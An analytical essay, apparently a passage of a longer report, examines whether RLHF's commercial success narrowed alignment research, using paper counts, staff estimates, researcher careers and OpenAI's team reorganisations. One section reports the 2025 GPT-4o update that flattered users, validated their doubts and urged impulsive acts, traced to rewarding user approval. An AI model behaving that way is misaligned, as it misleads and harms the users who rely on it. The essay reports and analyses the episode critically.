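The groups add up to 3,201 articles, more than the 2,845 that Kirchner and colleagues started with, so the shares are approximate. But theory was clearly the largest subject just before RLHF became a commercial success.

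Most of the drop from that 31% to the 3% for "safety by design" in the company count could come from the difference in sources, even if no researcher changed subject. Delaney and colleagues put theoretical work on agents in that category, but they counted no forum posts and nobody outside three companies. Kirchner and colleagues found that theorists mostly posted on the forum, while applied researchers mostly wrote preprints.

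The theory figure also depends on very few people. The five most prolific writers in the foundations group wrote or co-wrote up to 444 of its 988 articles. If two or three of them had slowed down, the count would have fallen sharply regardless of RLHF. And since alignment research began with theory and the other groups grew later, theory's share had presumably been falling for years.

### A different complaint about company research

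Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the largest count that covers both periods in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. In one of their tables, the row for all generative AI papers adds up to only 8,261 because it leaves out the 1,178 safety papers.

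The researchers picked out possible safety papers by keyword, then had a language model confirm the selections and assign each paper to one of eight categories. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions. Companies devoted 16% of their generative AI research to safety, slightly more than the 12% at universities.

Company safety research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while universities had come to do most of the work on ethics and bias. This shows concentration growing over time, which Delaney and colleagues could not show. But it is weaker evidence that company research narrowed than it first appears, because the alignment category includes both work on making a model helpful and functional for its users and work on detecting deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. The growth in "alignment" could therefore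 be mainly research that critics wanted more of, or mainly research they thought was crowding it out.

Strauss and colleagues were worried that companies studied models in the laboratory and neglected what happens once people use them. To test this, they searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses and behaviours, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination (a model making things up) and copyright. They found such words in 4% of all generative AI papers from companies and 6% of those from universities. Most of the papers on medicine or finance did not count as safety research.

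The gap of two percentage points hides a more interesting pattern.

| Subject | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictiveness and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

The share of papers about accuracy was about twice as large at companies as at universities, and the share about medicine and misinformation was less than half as large. Commercial incentives would produce that pattern, because customers complain about invented facts, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, though, and the keyword search would miss a paper about chatbots that flatter their users unless its title or abstract contained one of the chosen words.

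After credit was divided, the companies had fewer than half as many papers as the universities but more citations, about 120,000 compared with 79,000. The companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

Even this understates the gap. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations, while the 64 OpenAI papers they did count had 17,709 in total. Company research may therefore have narrowed what the field reads more than what it writes, since someone learning the subject from its most cited papers would first read about the topics that interest companies. But many of the people who cite InstructGPT are building products and have no particular interest in alignment, so its citations also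 reflect the commercial success of RLHF.

Strauss and colleagues blamed the concentration on both commerce and concern about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In their account, people with that concern see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study it before release and pay less attention to ordinary harms afterwards. Critics of RLHF, looking at much the same companies, complain instead that commerce drew researchers away from catastrophic risk.

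The disagreement reflects a long-standing division in the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and finds that work on AI safety and AI ethics forms two dense networks with few papers in between. A researcher from either side who counts papers will probably find the other side's subjects well covered and their own neglected.

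### The neglected subjects in 2025

Company papers are a small part of the literature. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers worldwide released about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, on a broad definition that includes algorithmic fairness. One reader of the company count suspected that researchers outside the three companies had written more than 90 papers on unlearning alone. If so, the companies could narrow their research considerably without the whole field narrowing.

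The best recent view of the wider field is the 2025 Shallow Review by Arb Research, a group that surveys technical AI safety every year. It covers December 2024 to November 2025 and sorts papers and forum posts into about 70 research agendas. Researchers now publish steadily on several subjects that were almost missing from the company papers.

| Subject | Three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | Whole field, December 2024 to November 2025 |
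|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 22 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 24 |
| Unlearning | 2 | 18 |
| Safety by design, including theory of agents | 2 | 23 |
| Model organisms (2025 figure: emergent misalignment only) | 1 | 17 |

Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Researchers study it by deliberately producing such models, so it is closely related to the model organisms work. There was almost no research on it before 2025.

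The two columns cover different populations, and the table doesn't show that companies changed course, though in some cases they did. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would start working on control if outsiders showed it was promising, and by 2025 the reviewers listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among those working on it. Emergent misalignment and safety by design relied more on philanthropists, governments and small nonprofits. This is roughly the division of labour Delaney and colleagues had hoped for.

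The table also doesn't measure how fast these subjects grew. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the 2025 edition has about 800 links, compared with roughly 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but the reviewers thought the field was growing by only about 20% a year. Most of the increase must therefore have come from a more thorough search. The reviewers also changed their categories, making multi-agent work a main heading for the first time, so readers can't track a subject across all three editions by comparing its totals.

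The 2025 review lists about 770 papers and posts across all the agendas. About 26% are on interpretability and related study of models' internals, and 24% are on evaluations. Only 18 items, or 2%, fall under "iterative alignment", the reviewers' name for repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs during or after pretraining, which includes RLHF. Adding work on training data, written rules for models and the shaping of a model's character brings the share to about 8%. On these figures, the published field was far from having narrowed to behavioural training by 2025.

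Theory is the area most likely to have really declined. It made up about 35% of the articles Kirchner and colleagues sorted in 2022, excluding governance, and about 8% of the 2025 Shallow Review, which doesn't cover governance. Both projects drew on forum posts as well as preprints, so this comparison is fairer than one with company papers. It still exaggerates the fall, because Kirchner and colleagues included nearly every forum post, while the 2025 reviewers kept only about a third of the links they gathered and acknowledged that they mostly captured problems already clear enough to write a paper about. Some of the decline in theory's share is probably real, but the amount of work on theory may not have fallen.

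### Unpublished work and the question of cause

Iterative alignment is at the centre of the whole dispute and probably has the largest staff, yet it accounts for only 2% of the papers, which is another reason to be wary of paper counts. Arb Research describes it as the work of post-training teams at most AI companies and estimates, with heavy qualifications, that more than 500 people work on it full-time. No other agenda in the review has an estimate nearly as large.

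Secrecy probably explains part of the discrepancy, since companies have the most reason to withhold findings related to their products. Strauss and colleagues found that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024 at several of the institutions they followed, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cited a press report that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons, and noted that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models.

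Researchers also miss product work because of how they build their samples. Strauss and colleagues excluded product announcements and system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its safety testing. Much of what a company does to make a product behave well appears only there, if it is published at all.

Papers also differ enormously in the effort behind them. InstructGPT, which used 40 contractors, counts as one paper, and so does a short update on an interpretability team's progress. Paper counts don't track funding either. Delaney and colleagues noted that ARIA, a British government research agency, was putting £59 million into AI with mathematical safety guarantees, yet the Shallow Review lists only five papers on that agenda for 2025. A paper count therefore makes this well-funded subject look neglected for now, though the programme may produce more papers later.

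Even a perfect count of papers would not show why researchers changed subject. Interpretability and evaluations both grew while RLHF was becoming commercially important, but governments also encouraged work on evaluations because they wanted evidence about dangerous capabilities. Theory may have declined for other reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of the main supporters of theoretical work on agents, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time. RLHF may have contributed indirectly, if the success of chatbots convinced people there that powerful AI was closer. A count of theory papers could not distinguish this from researchers leaving for better-paid product work, since both would reduce the number published.

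## How many researchers there are and where they went

Headcounts test the claim that RLHF drew alignment researchers into product work more directly than paper counts do. By the narrowest count, the three leading AI companies employ about 14% of technical safety researchers. Counting the staff who tune commercial models as safety researchers raises the companies' share to about 53%. Neither figure shows that anyone changed jobs because of RLHF. Career records are slightly better evidence on that question, and they show that few of RLHF's best-known developers ended up tuning chatbots.

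### A field that roughly doubled

The main source, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), tries to list every technical AI safety organisation and estimates each one's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers count as one. It describes these estimates as intuitive guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's research. It counts 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations in 2025, compared with about 300 in the same author's 2022 estimate. Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 FTEs to about 500.

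The author also fitted a curve to the years since 2010 and found that technical staff grew by 21% a year. That figure depends on the crude assumption that every organisation has always had its present size, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded. One commenter remembered at most 30 people doing this research anywhere in 2015. The curve showed about 50 for that year, which the author agreed was too high.

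Growth from 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 works out at 26% a year, but the 2022 estimate missed some organisations. The groups on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 now have 386 FTEs in total, and growth from that starting point would be only 16% a year. Because the 386 figure uses present sizes, it may overstate the 2022 total and make growth look slower. The true rate since ChatGPT could be anywhere from 16% to 26% a year, or higher if the older organisations have grown a lot.

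Because each organisation's size is held fixed, the curve doesn't change when a researcher moves from a nonprofit to OpenAI or when Anthropic's safety teams expand. It changes only when an organisation opens or closes, so it is nearly useless for tracking movement into companies. The list of organisations behind it, however, shows how much of the field is new.

Organisations that started in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 FTEs, or 40%. Only five of those 243 are at a major AI developer, Meta. The largest of these organisations is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, more than any company on the list. About two-thirds of the 243 are at organisations that the author classed under evaluations or interpretability. So a good deal of work other than chatbot tuning appeared after chatbots became a business, which fits the paper counts.

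Theory did worse here too. The list has 18 FTEs in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. Ten of them belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the author treats as having closed as a technical organisation in 2024. The institute also appears on the non-technical list, with five people in advocacy. If that is typical, some of the people missing from theory went into politics rather than product teams.

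One commenter compared the 21% with an estimate that the number of researchers improving AI capabilities grows by 30–40% a year. If both rates held for three years, the number of safety researchers would grow by more than three-quarters, but their ratio to capabilities researchers would fall by roughly a fifth to a third.

### Are the company teams too small?

The list gives OpenAI 15 FTEs, Anthropic 40 and Google DeepMind 30, for a total of 85 of the 604 FTEs listed, or 14%. Several commenters doubted these figures. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another was surprised by how low the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were and asked how the author got them.

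The author replied that the count covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that it relied partly on the companies' published agendas and papers. They accepted that it might be too low, since the companies had grown quickly, and that it missed staff who work on safety some of the time. Papers are also an unreliable guide to a team's size when the company keeps part of its research private.

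Arb Research's 2025 Shallow Review lists 17 people under OpenAI's safety work, two more than the headcount's total for the company, and labels them only "some names". The comparison is rough, because the 17 include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board but is not on its research staff, and others may divide their time. Still, the review lists separate OpenAI teams for alignment, preparedness and safety systems, the last with several groups of its own, and 15 people would be a small staff for all of them.

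Another commenter noticed that each new version of the dataset raises the figures for past years, apparently because the author keeps finding people who were already working on safety. The commenter extrapolated from earlier revisions and suggested that the true total was 50–100% higher than the current figure. The author thought the broader list of organisations and the change of method explained part of the increases.

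An undercount lowers the companies' share only if the list misses a larger fraction of their researchers than of everyone else's. That is plausible, but the difference would have to be very large to change the overall finding. If the company teams were twice as large as listed, their share would rise from 14% to 25%. For the three companies to employ half the field, their safety teams would need about 519 people, six times the number on the list.

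The figures are also a year old and may be out of date, because the companies have been hiring. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling every year. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, the largest training programme for AI safety researchers. If all 40 of Anthropic's listed researchers became 120 in a year while everyone else grew by 21%, the three companies' share would reach about 22%. That probably overestimates the effect, since Alignment Science is only one of Anthropic's safety teams.

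### Fourteen percent or fifty-three

The headcount leaves out post-training teams, which Arb Research estimated at more than 500 full-time equivalents. Adding 500 people to both the companies' count and the total gives the companies 585 of 1,104, or 53%.

| Who counts | At the companies | Whole field | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams as listed | 85 | 604 | 14% |
| Safety teams at twice the listed size | 170 | 689 | 25% |
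| Listed teams and 250 post-training staff | 335 | 854 | 39% |
| Listed teams and 500 post-training staff | 585 | 1,104 | 53% |

The 53% is a rough figure. Arb Research gave only a lower limit, and its estimate covers most AI companies, whereas the 85 work at just three. If 300 of the 500 worked for those three, their share of the enlarged field would be 35%. Some people may also appear in both sources, because a researcher on a company's alignment team can spend part of the year preparing a model for release. The companies would lose their majority if fewer than 434 of the post-training staff qualified.

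The choice between 14% and 53% depends mostly on whether alignment research includes product tuning that doesn't address the problem of checking systems more capable than their human reviewers. The same team may include someone who spends the year making a chatbot less wordy, which has little to do with that problem, and someone who works out how to reward a model for code that no reviewer fully understands, which might have a lot to do with it.

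Headcounts from different years may also not cover the same work. InstructGPT came from OpenAI's alignment team, so a 2021 count would have included the people who built it. Post-training teams now do much the same work, and the 2025 headcount leaves it out. A company's number of alignment researchers could therefore fall because of a reorganisation, even if everyone kept doing the same job. Critics who want to show that product work absorbed alignment research need to count this work in both years or in neither.

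The claim about talent depends on how many of the 500 would otherwise have done alignment research with no immediate product use. Most probably would not have, since companies need post-training engineers whether or not they care about alignment, and people with the right skills could have found well-paid work elsewhere in the technology industry. But even a small fraction would matter in a field this size. If one in ten would have gone into other alignment research, the loss is 50 people, or about a tenth of the number of technical researchers on the list outside the three companies. If one in fifty would have, the loss is ten people, about as many as work at Redwood Research.

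### Where the developers of RLHF went

The people who created RLHF are a natural test case because they had safety motives and a skill that suddenly became valuable. Six people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the modern method, and the InstructGPT paper lists nine of its 20 authors as primary. Christiano and Leike are in both groups, so the total is 13 people. The later careers of five of them are well documented, as are those of three InstructGPT authors outside this group.

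| | Part in RLHF | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2017 paper and InstructGPT | Founded a nonprofit, advised the US government, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Jan Leike | 2017 paper and InstructGPT | Co-leads Alignment Science at Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | 2017 paper | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | 2017 paper | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Ryan Lowe | InstructGPT (team lead) | Research on aligning AI with human institutions |
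| John Schulman | InstructGPT | Moved to Anthropic in 2024 |
| Amanda Askell | InstructGPT | Moved to Anthropic by early 2022 |
| Jacob Hilton | InstructGPT | Theoretical alignment research |

Christiano has moved furthest from product work. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. The foundation says he then became a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation, which controls OpenAI. The foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined that board too. He kept his government post and agreed to stay out of the center's work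 on OpenAI and on model evaluations.

Leike's career is harder to classify, because he did both kinds of work. According to *Jan Leike*, a short MATS profile, he prototyped RLHF at DeepMind, then helped develop InstructGPT and ChatGPT and align GPT-4 at OpenAI. He also co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems far more capable than people, and now co-leads Alignment Science at Anthropic. A headcount would list him under one kind of work in 2022 and another in 2024, although he had worked on human feedback and on harder versions of the supervision problem throughout.

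Schulman also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment (Fortune, 2024). He left Anthropic early the next year, so a record of where someone went can be out of date within months. Amodei and Brown were among the former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki. Askell had joined them by the time the InstructGPT paper appeared, and Arb Research still lists her among the company's safety researchers.

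Lowe and Hilton took up subjects with little obvious commercial value. Arb Research lists Lowe alongside the Meaning Alignment Institute, a small research group, under work on fitting AI into the best human practices and institutions instead of giving it a separate set of goals. It lists Hilton under work associated with ARC on explaining a neural network's behaviour mathematically to predict when a new input will produce something extreme. These listings are by subject, so they are better evidence of what the two men work on than of who pays them.

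Two of the eight founded Anthropic, three joined its safety or alignment teams, one went to a nonprofit and then a government institute, and two do research outside the large developers. None took a job that was plainly product tuning. The founders, Amodei and Brown, are hard to classify because Anthropic's safety research depends on sales of its models, and they have probably done more to commercialise AI than any post-training engineer.

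The timing weakens the case that commercial success determined where these researchers worked. Amodei, Brown and Christiano had all left OpenAI by the end of 2021, before InstructGPT became the default on its API and a year before ChatGPT. Several of these researchers had worked at AI companies since at least 2017, so RLHF's commercial success can't explain why they were there, though it may well have affected what they could do.

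Eight people is also a small sample, and an unrepresentative one because newspapers and foundations report the moves of prominent people. It leaves out six of InstructGPT's nine primary authors (Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Xu Jiang, Diogo Almeida, Carroll Wainwright and Pamela Mishkin), as well as Shane Legg and Miljan Martic from the 2017 paper. One would expect product teams to want the engineers who built the first commercial version of RLHF. Depending on what the eight omitted authors did, the share of the 13 authors who went into product work could be anywhere from zero to 62%. These careers show that developing RLHF did not commit a researcher to product tuning, but they are much weaker evidence of how common that path was.

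Five of the eight went to a single company, Anthropic. Kidd thinks that the field's main strategy, measured by money and staff, is now to build AI systems good enough to speed up alignment research. He credits Leike with the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for such a system. That strategy needs strong models, and it came largely from people who had spent years training them. Counting the people who left for product teams would not reveal this kind of change in what the field works on.

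### Where newcomers go

Training programmes provide a larger and more recent sample. MATS places junior researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, and most continue for another six months or more. Kidd said that 80% of the programme's 446 past fellows had found permanent work in AI safety. His figure includes people doing independent research on grants as well as those with jobs.

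Eighty percent of 446 is about 357 people. If they all worked in the field by the 2025 headcount's definition, MATS alumni would make up nearly a third of the 1,100 technical and non-technical staff it counted. That is possible for a programme of this size, but the share would also look this high if the headcount had missed many people, or if MATS used a looser definition of AI safety work.

The 80% figure also doesn't show what sort of safety work the alumni do. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* comes closer to showing this. It covers more than 600 alumni of nine programmes, including MATS, and found that most of those working in AI safety were at nonprofits. In the comments, its author estimated that 4.5% of the alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

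If the 4.5% figure is right, few of the people who recently trained for safety research have gone straight into ordinary company jobs. The author used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and described the results as directional. The sample includes only alumni who mentioned their programme on LinkedIn, and people who had lost interest in safety might not mention it. The figure also excludes people on safety teams whose work goes straight into a product, who are the group that most concerns critics.

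MATS has also surveyed its own alumni, but *Where do MATS alumni go? (2026)* describes the 123 respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people. Respondents credited the programme with improving their research skills, CVs and connections. The analysis treats those answers as opinions about the programme's effect, since nobody knows what the respondents would have done without it.

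Placement rates from these programmes could also be misleading, in the critics' favour or against them, because of whom the programmes admit. A fellow who has spent three months on a safety project under a safety researcher has already shown unusual commitment to the subject. An equally able engineer who goes straight from university to a post-training team never enters the sample. If RLHF's success changed that engineer's plans, a placement rate of 80% or even 100% would not show it.

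### Pay, and who fills the empty chair

Higher pay gives researchers a reason to prefer companies. Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer joining a frontier company's safety team could earn around $350,000, while FAR.AI, a nonprofit, had paid its research scientists roughly $100,000–170,000, though it might since have raised its rates. The company figure is two to three and a half times as high, before any gain in the value of company shares. Kidd guessed that mid-level and senior staff on the companies' safety teams earned more than $1 million, but said he had no private data.

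Some nonprofits try to compete on pay. Kidd believed that METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, offered more than $300,000 for most positions. He also said that frontier companies pay safety researchers at the same rates as other technical staff, so people give up income by working at a nonprofit, not by working on safety. High salaries can draw a researcher from a nonprofit into a company, but because the company pays both teams equally, the researcher then has no financial reason to leave the safety team for the product team. Pay is therefore a better explanation for a change in where alignment researchers work than for a change in what they work on, unless the company decides what its safety team should do.

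The pay gap also doesn't establish why any particular person moved. A researcher who joins a company gets more money, more computing power, stronger models and often better-known colleagues all at once, and a résumé doesn't show which of these was decisive.

The loss to the rest of the field when a researcher moves depends on who takes over their work. Applications to MATS have grown by 40–70% a year, much faster than the field, and the programme accepts only about 7% of those who apply to its mentors. This suggests that a nonprofit could replace a junior researcher fairly easily. But Kidd also reported that hiring managers with money and vacancies found it extremely hard to recruit, because they needed people who could soon lead projects and manage others. He thought people who could start new lines of research were even rarer, and usually already ran their own organisations.

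Alignment research may therefore lose very little when a company hires ten recent graduates for post-training, but lose a whole project when a company hires a single experienced research lead. In a headcount, the graduates appear as the larger loss. A headcount also doesn't show whether the lead would have burned out at the nonprofit, or whether a company safety team gave them the computing power to do the same project better.

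Better evidence would come from applicants who narrowly missed getting a post-training job. Companies know who they are, and public profiles would show what many of them did next. If most went into ordinary software engineering, product teams were competing for staff mainly with the rest of the technology industry. If a large share went into interpretability, theory or scalable oversight, that would suggest that those who were hired would otherwise have done the same, and that RLHF's commercial success drew researchers away from those subjects.

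## What happened to the alignment teams inside the companies

A company can change what its alignment researchers do without anyone changing employer. Team histories show some of these changes, which career records miss. In one clear case at OpenAI, alignment researchers moved into product work when part of the team that had brought RLHF to language models split off to put it into production. OpenAI's later reorganisations mostly closed specialist teams or placed them under research managers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sell chatbots tuned with RLHF, and both have kept groups that focus on the risks of more advanced systems.

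| OpenAI team | Period | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model alignment | From 2018 | RLHF for language models, then methods that go beyond it | Some members left to form a production team; Jan Leike took over the rest in 2021 |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Supervising systems more capable than people | OpenAI closed it |
| Safety Systems | From 2023 | Releasing current models safely | Under a vice president for research and safety since July 2026 |
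| Preparedness | From 2023 | Testing models for catastrophic risks | Lost its separate head in 2026; whether OpenAI disbanded it is disputed |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI closed it and moved its staff to other teams |

### A research team and its production offshoot

In a 2023 defence of RLHF research, Paul Christiano recounted the team's early history. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using an algorithm to simulate the human feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Christiano next wanted a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of iterated amplification by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected. An early attempt with his colleague Alec Radford used an older type of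 network and didn't look promising enough to scale up.

Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, wanted to begin with RLHF and then move on to debate. In 2018 he started a larger team to tune language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over.

After the team's follow-up project on summaries, the method seemed ready for production, and some members began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Others began studying tasks that people could manage only if AI systems did parts of the work. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over the alignment team.

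RLHF led some alignment researchers into product work, but its commercial success came too late to be why the first ones moved. The production effort was under way nearly two years before ChatGPT, though the researchers may well have expected the method to be useful to customers. Christiano described members of the team starting the work themselves. He mentioned no instruction from management, but his account is short and could easily have left one out. He also didn't say how many people moved.

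A separate production team could have helped the remaining team by taking over requests that would otherwise interrupt research, or hurt it by taking the best engineers. Leike's team did go on to study how AI systems could help people find faults in other systems' answers, so it had not dropped the harder problem. The separation wasn't complete, since Leike and Christiano both co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

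The researchers who moved towards the product also gained a good deal of control over it. They hired the raters and wrote their instructions, so they largely decided what OpenAI's first commercially tuned model would learn to do.

### Superalignment

In 2023 OpenAI reorganised its safety work by how advanced the systems were. Its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, had stepped down in July, and the company gave up looking for a successor. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) lists the three teams that replaced his. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed the risks of the underlying models, and Superalignment worked on systems smarter than people.

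Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had launched Superalignment that July. They believed RLHF would not be enough for systems too capable for people to judge. They gave themselves four years to make a breakthrough, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese article on the companies' safety teams. They wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use a lot of computing power to have it work on aligning superintelligence.

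In one of its experiments, the team trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. The labels were often wrong, so the team added a term to the training objective that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was far better than the weaker model but worse than GPT-4 could do with correct labels.

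In its first months, Superalignment fitted the defenders' account rather well. Its research had no obvious use in the next version of ChatGPT and was the kind of work that critics say RLHF crowded out. Yet one of the main developers of InstructGPT was leading it, inside the company that had profited most visibly from RLHF.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote in a series of public posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that they had reached a breaking point. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which made its research harder and harder. He thought OpenAI should devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. His best-known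 charge was that safety culture had come second to new products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Leike complained about resources and attention. He did not accuse OpenAI of turning his researchers into product engineers or blame RLHF, and in the same posts he listed InstructGPT among his team's achievements. A company with a fast-growing chatbot has many other uses for its computing power, whatever method it used to tune the chatbot. His resignation is therefore better evidence that commercial success took resources and attention from long-term research than that RLHF in particular did.

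Leike resigned over a disagreement, and his account naturally gives his side of it. Fortune (2024) also reported that Superalignment had not received the computing power OpenAI promised it, which supports his most specific claim. The two accounts may not be independent, because the people best placed to know about the shortage were on his team.

OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research organisation. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed safety and responsibility teams, and that all three companies preferred having the work done throughout the company to keeping it in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a place in decisions. Superalignment's history complicates both arguments. The dedicated team ran short of computing power even though a co-founder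 of the company led it. After it closed, John Schulman took charge of alignment research but left for Anthropic within three months, which gives little support to the new arrangement.

The departures went well beyond the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that the number of staff working on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. If Kokotajlo was right, the share working on long-term risk fell from around 4% to around 1%. These percentages rely on one former employee's count, which depends on whose work he thought qualified.

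Kokotajlo was describing people who left OpenAI, whereas critics of RLHF worry mostly about people who stay and work on products. Leike and Schulman both left for safety or alignment jobs at Anthropic. OpenAI lost much of its capacity for long-term research in 2024, but the field may have lost much less.

### A model that flattered its users

Nearly a year after Superalignment closed, OpenAI's training method failed publicly. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a detailed post-mortem on 2 May.

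The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

A simple case with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training combines a main reward with a reward from users, and gives the users' part a weight of w:

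$$R = (1 - w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

An honest answer scores 6 on the main reward and 4 on the users' reward, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. Training on the main reward alone favours the honest answer. If the users' reward makes up 20% of the combined score, both answers score 5.6. Above 20%, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main reward still scores the honest one higher.

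When Stiennon and colleagues optimized too strongly in 2020, people liked the results less. In 2025, users apparently did like OpenAI's updated model, which the company had tested on a small share of them before release, with favourable results. But people can approve of an answer that is bad for them, so measuring their approval more accurately would not have helped.

Before the release, some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against good scores and satisfied users. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a release even when the numbers looked good.

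Critics can fairly cite the episode as a case where users' approval, a signal close to what a business wants, made a model worse, and where the same kind of signal then outweighed expert judgement. It is weaker evidence about alignment teams. OpenAI didn't say which teams the testers belonged to, so outsiders can't tell whether a team like Superalignment would have caught the problem, or whether the company would have listened. And OpenAI corrected the fault within days because so many people noticed it. A model that misled its users more subtly might have passed the same tests without causing an outcry.

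### Mission Alignment

OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, four months after closing Superalignment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced Joshua Achiam as its leader on the day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was resigning. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven employees had moved to other teams and that Achiam would become "chief futurist".

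This team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, although its name suggests a second Superalignment and 苗 describes it as that team's successor. According to Data Phoenix, it helped explain the mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and was supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with the mission. OpenAI called it a support function. Closing such a team may affect how a company makes decisions, particularly if someone on it was willing to object when the company strayed from its mission. But closing this one probably removed very little technical research, so a count of disbanded alignment teams would be a better measure of lost alignment research if it left this team out or gave it a small weight.

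Nothing suggests that the closure had much to do with product tuning, either. The seven went to different parts of the company, and Achiam's new role was to study how AI would change the world.

### Safety under research

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected many more people. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Achiam left the same week after nine years at the company.

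According to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on Wired's, Chen explained the change by saying he wanted safety work integrated with frontier model development, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also told staff, in a memo seen by Wired and summarised by Fast Feed, that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety staff.

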